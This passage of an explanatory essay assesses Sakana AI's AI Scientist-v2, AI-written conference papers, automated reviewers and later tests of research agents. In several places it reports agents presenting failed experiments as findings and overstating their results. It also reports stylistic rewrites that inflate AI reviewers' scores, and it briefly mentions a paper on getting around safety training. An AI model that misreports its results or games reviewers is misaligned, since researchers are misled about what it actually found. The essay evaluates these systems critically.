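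After complaints about AI-generated papers and reviews, ICLR (2025) announced on 19 November that papers with extensive, undisclosed use of language models would be rejected without a full review. ICLR used detection software to flag suspicious papers, but acted only if a senior reviewer found concrete evidence, such as invented references. These rules were binding for the main conference, but ICLR only recommended them for the 2026 workshops, so a workshop like ICBINB could still have chosen differently.

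In 2026, ICLR's written policy ruled out papers with no human author, but it did not rule out a paper written entirely by a model if a person disclosed this and took responsibility for it. Yanan Sui, a researcher at Tsinghua University, has said that ICLR bars purely AI-written papers from its main conference. This is correct only if "purely AI-written" means that the paper has no human author.

The newest rules, for ICLR 2027, do not contain such a ban either. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires every paper to include a section on AI use. Authors must disclose AI help with proposing hypotheses, designing experiments, implementing methods and interpreting results, all of which The AI Scientist-v2 does. The policy only recommends disclosing AI help with drafting parts of the paper.

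Under these rules, the 2025 experiment would need special permission at the main conference. Reviewers would see the disclosure in the paper, so they could not first judge the paper on its merits. Sakana also could not withdraw it quietly after the submission deadline, because under the 2027 author guidelines ICLR keeps such papers public and immediately reveals their authors. The guidelines also limit each author to 20 papers, and teams in which nobody has published at a major machine learning venue to one per author, because the growth in submissions has strained the review system.

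Agents4Science, a conference held online in October 2025, avoided the problem of consent by openly inviting AI-written papers, so everyone involved knew what they were reading. AI systems were the main authors and also did much of the reviewing, while human experts assessed the leading papers. The conference accepted 48 of 314 submissions, or about 15%, a much lower rate than ICBINB's. It had no ordinary human-written papers, so the scores could not show how the AI-written ones compared with them.

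## What the result shows about automated research

The workshop result could support three claims about The AI Scientist-v2: that it can write a paper reviewers accept, that it can do so reliably, and that its papers add to knowledge.

One success in three submissions is good evidence that the system can write an acceptable paper, since a single example is enough to show that it's possible. Three reviewers scored the paper above the threshold, although people had picked it from many drafts.

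The result is weak evidence of reliability. Three submissions are too few to estimate a success rate, and because people chose which papers to submit, the result doesn't show how many runs would have failed. Lu and colleagues acknowledge in Nature that the system cannot consistently meet even a workshop's standard.

The result is not evidence that the paper added to knowledge. The paper's training and test data overlapped, so its research question remained unanswered.

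### The trend or the paper?

Jeff Clune agrees that the paper was mediocre but thinks its quality matters less than the direction of progress. In Nature, Lu and colleagues, including Clune, argue that once something begins to work in machine learning, even badly, more computing power and better models often make it surpass human performance within a few years. Clune told Scientific American to expect "a lot of slop and garbage" at first, and later AI systems that are far better at science than people. Lu and colleagues allow for exceptions, noting that language models are still easy to fool and often confidently wrong, and that it is unclear whether they can make great conceptual leaps.

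Maria Liakata, who studies language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told the same magazine that the approach was "without any real novelty". She expects that in future people will work with AI agents, scrutinising and contributing to the agents' work, rather than leaving discovery entirely to them.

The point about novelty is fair, since the system mostly connects existing models, but it also partly supports Clune's case. If the system's ability comes mainly from those models, better models should produce better papers without any new idea about how to connect them. The Nature paper tests this with two graphs.

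### Scores that rise with newer models

Both graphs rely on the team's Automated Reviewer, which runs on OpenAI's o4-mini. It reviews a paper five times under the NeurIPS conference guidelines. A further step combines the five reviews into a score from 1 to 10 and a decision.

The first graph plots the scores of AI-generated papers against the release dates of the models that wrote them, from GPT-4 in 2023 to Gemini 2.5 in 2025. Papers by newer models score higher, and release date accounts for about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517). Each point is an average of only three or six papers. The graph also combines papers from the first and second versions of the AI Scientist, so differences between the versions could distort the trend.

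The second graph shows that the average score rose when the system could try more experiments. The team generated 30 papers at each of four search sizes, up to about 30 nodes. The whole graph covers only scores from about 3.2 to 4.0, however, and even a borderline acceptance is a 5 on the NeurIPS form.

Sakana AI calls the first graph "a clear scaling law". The term usually means a formula that engineers can use to predict performance from a measured quantity, such as computing power. The graph plots scores against release dates, which are not that kind of quantity, and a line through two years of scores does not show how long the rise will last.

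### Can the Automated Reviewer judge papers?

The team tested its Automated Reviewer on papers that ICLR had already accepted or rejected. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepted and the share of rejected papers that it also rejected. Random guessing scores about 50%. The reviewer scored 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024, some of which o4-mini may have seen in training, and 66% on papers from 2025, which o4-mini could not have seen.

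The human figure for comparison is also 66%. It comes from an experiment at NeurIPS 2021, in which the organisers sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees to see how often they agreed. The matching totals hide opposite kinds of error:

| | Human committees, NeurIPS 2021 | Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |
| False positives (accepts a rejected paper) | 17% | 52% |
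| False negatives (rejects an accepted paper) | 52% | 17% |
| F1 score | 0.49 | 0.67 |

The Automated Reviewer would accept about half of the papers that ICLR rejected. This is a serious weakness in a tool for judging AI-generated papers, because most of them probably don't deserve acceptance. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 such papers do. At the error rates in the table, the Automated Reviewer would accept 83 of the good papers and 468 of the bad ones, so only 15% of the papers it accepted would be good, compared with 24% for the human committees.

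Lu and colleagues emphasise that their Automated Reviewer beats the human F1 score. F1 combines the share of good papers a reviewer finds with the share of its acceptances that are correct, and it tends to be higher when more of the sample is good papers. ICLR had accepted about 44% of the 2025 sample, while the NeurIPS acceptance rate inferred from the human figures is roughly a quarter. With the same error rates and a quarter of papers accepted, the Automated Reviewer's F1 would fall to about 0.49, the same as the human score, so its advantage seems to come from the sample. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between the two conferences is inexact, and say that no better data exist.

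A lenient reviewer can still rank papers correctly, so the false positives alone do not undermine the trend. It would be a bigger problem if newer models raised their scores by writing in a style that AI reviewers rate highly. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of style by having language models rewrite 60 ICLR 2026 papers without new experiments, then comparing AI reviewers' scores before and after. Across 24 combinations of prompts, rewriting models and reviewing models, the average score rose by 0.45 points out of 10. Rewriting a paper cost about 25 cents and mostly added cautious words such as "may" and emphatic ones such as "robust".

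Baumann and colleagues did not test Sakana AI's reviewer, so the size of the effect there is unknown. But an increase of 0.45 is more than half the range of the graph on search size. That graph is probably less vulnerable to the effect, because a bigger search changes the experiments and not the model writing the papers. The graph on newer models is more vulnerable, since each new model also brings a new writing style. *The Little Scientist* (2026), a paper on another research agent, makes the related criticism that Sakana AI's systems use a reviewer that shares the biases of the model writing the papers.

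Some evidence suggests that the scores also reflect real results. In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) describe Sakana AI's successor to The AI Scientist-v2. They ran it 70 times on five machine learning tasks, with 14 combinations of language models and coding tools, and had o4-mini review the papers. Runs with better measured performance tended to get higher scores, but the correlation was moderate (0.44) and almost disappeared on one task. Newer models generally scored higher here too, but Lange and colleagues call the score only a proxy for how reviewers would see a paper, not proof that the science is correct.

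The direction of the trend is easier to believe than its size. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, also finds rapid improvement in abilities relevant to AI research. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those abilities are getting harder to measure.

### What later systems achieved

People have often been enthusiastic about automated research before it was tested. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) reports that when Sakana AI released the first AI Scientist, its most positive reviewers had not tried it. Researchers have since given later systems harder tests.

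Intology's Zochi met a much higher standard than ICBINB's in 2025, when the main ACL conference accepted its paper "Tempest", on getting around language models' safety training over the course of a conversation. The main conference accepted 1,700 of more than 8,300 submissions, or about 20%. Intology said that people helped only with preparing the manuscript, such as making figures and formatting citations. According to Scientific American, however, people also verified the results before submission and communicated with the reviewers. Verifying the results could have caught the worst error in the ICBINB paper, and The AI Scientist-v2 never had to answer reviewers. "Tempest" is strong evidence that AI can do most of the work on a good conference paper, but weaker evidence that it can do all of it.

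An acceptance also does not show how many other papers failed. This is one reason Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoided blind review. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differ from what a model for tabular data can handle. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments.

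The human authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, fixed faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Their research judgement was much worse. They began with sensible hypotheses similar to the human authors' own, but dropped them after quick tests on small datasets and presented the failures as findings. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the experiments. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

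These papers have a lot in common with the successful ICBINB paper, which also reported a negative result from a small artificial dataset. A specialist who had spent months on the same question might have graded that paper just as harshly.

The test was limited to two questions, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, and Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with stronger models. Still, both graders found minor results in the agents' work that interested them.

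Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used a measurement instead of the graders' judgement. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published. The human technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes, and the models in the test had never seen it. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, even though the experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The comparison was demanding, because the human technique was a published success and many human attempts at new techniques also fail. But the agents' reports also overstated what they had found, which makes the agents poor judges of whether they have discovered anything.

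Agents do better when they can improve a score step by step, though they often do so by recombining known ideas. In a 2026 test by the AI company Prime Intellect, newer models differed greatly in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results, but none found a fundamentally new method. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that chose its own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers rated them borderline or better for a workshop, too weak for a main conference, and low in novelty. Nobody calibrated those ratings against human decisions, so they are only a rough guide.

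### Sakana AI's return to human help

The paper on The Agentic Scientist is closer to Liakata's view than Sakana AI's earlier announcements were. Lange and colleagues write that fully autonomous agents produce a limited range of ideas and tend to pursue small improvements. Their system can run alone, but they worked with it on the one paper they sent to human reviewers. ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life, accepted that paper as a talk, with one strong acceptance, one weak acceptance and one weak rejection.

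People chose the topic, a way of training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each connection should change. They also set the rules for a valid experiment and picked the benchmarks. The system proposed variants, wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the paper. People then checked that the code matched the hypotheses, that the figures matched the code, and that every cited work existed and supported the claim. They replaced a claim that the new method "significantly exceeds" a standard one with a claim that the two perform about equally well. Before submission, they added 664 words (about 18% of the draft) and deleted 405 (about 11%).

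These checks cover much of what went wrong in the ICBINB paper, whose code did not match its description. The ALIFE paper therefore shows what the system can do with careful supervisors, but not how many errors would have remained without them.

Lange and colleagues also report autonomous runs with measurable gains. In one, the system worked on a method that turns documents into small add-ons for a language model, so the model can answer questions without rereading the text. The system found that combining all the add-ons at once made the model's answers unreliable. Selecting add-ons according to the question, along with two smaller changes, raised accuracy to 98%, compared with at most about 52% for designs that ignored the question. This is better evidence of a contribution to knowledge than a reviewer's score, although the test used artificial documents and Lange and colleagues say the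 idea needs testing elsewhere.

### Why mathematics is different

Mathematics offers a way to check AI-generated research without relying on reviewers. In October 2026, OpenAI released mathematics manuscripts written by AI, many with proofs that a computer can check. In Lean, a programming language made for this purpose, a proof passes only if every step follows from the ones before it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and decide whether the result is interesting, but they do not have to trust the author or a reviewer that the proof is correct.

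An experimental paper has no equivalent check. A computer could rerun the ICBINB paper's code and confirm its numbers, but the conclusion would still be unsupported, because the test set overlapped with the training set. To see the problem, someone has to understand what the experiment was supposed to show.

In biology, a real finding can still leave the important question unanswered. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 AI agents had searched a huge DNA database and found an enzyme system resembling the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Bassi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that the company's own experts do not know what the system does, and Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the discovery has proved controversial.

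### Cheap papers and scarce reviewers

Even mediocre AI-generated papers could burden peer review if they are cheap enough to produce. ICLR 2026 had 19,490 papers under review, which received 75,800 reviews, or almost four each. At Clune's estimate of $140 a paper, generating another 19,490 would cost about $2.7 million, and reviewing them at the same rate would take another 75,800 reviews.

Reviewers were already struggling in 2026. Baumann and colleagues report that detection software classified 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews as AI-generated. ICML rejected 497 papers that year after catching reviewers who had used language models despite agreeing not to. Using AI to review the extra papers would relieve the reviewer shortage, but it would also let authors easily raise their scores with a 25-cent rewrite. Adding more AI reviewers would also bring in few independent opinions, because in the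 study by Baumann and colleagues, AI scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.49) than with human scores (0.15).

Peer reviewers already miss errors that a quick search would expose. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found about 300 papers at ACL's conferences that cited works that do not exist. Half were from EMNLP 2025, which had accepted more than 100 of them for its main programme or its companion volume. Many of these papers may be mostly human work.

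Aaron Schein, a data scientist at the University of Chicago who helped organise ICBINB, told Scientific American that nobody will be able to take away the power to generate scientific papers, and that the technology will only improve. He is probably right, especially as Sakana AI has published the code for its systems. Conferences can still control how much they review, as ICLR is trying to do with its 2027 limit of 20 papers per author. But that limit only affects the most prolific authors, and would do little if thousands of people each submitted a few more papers.
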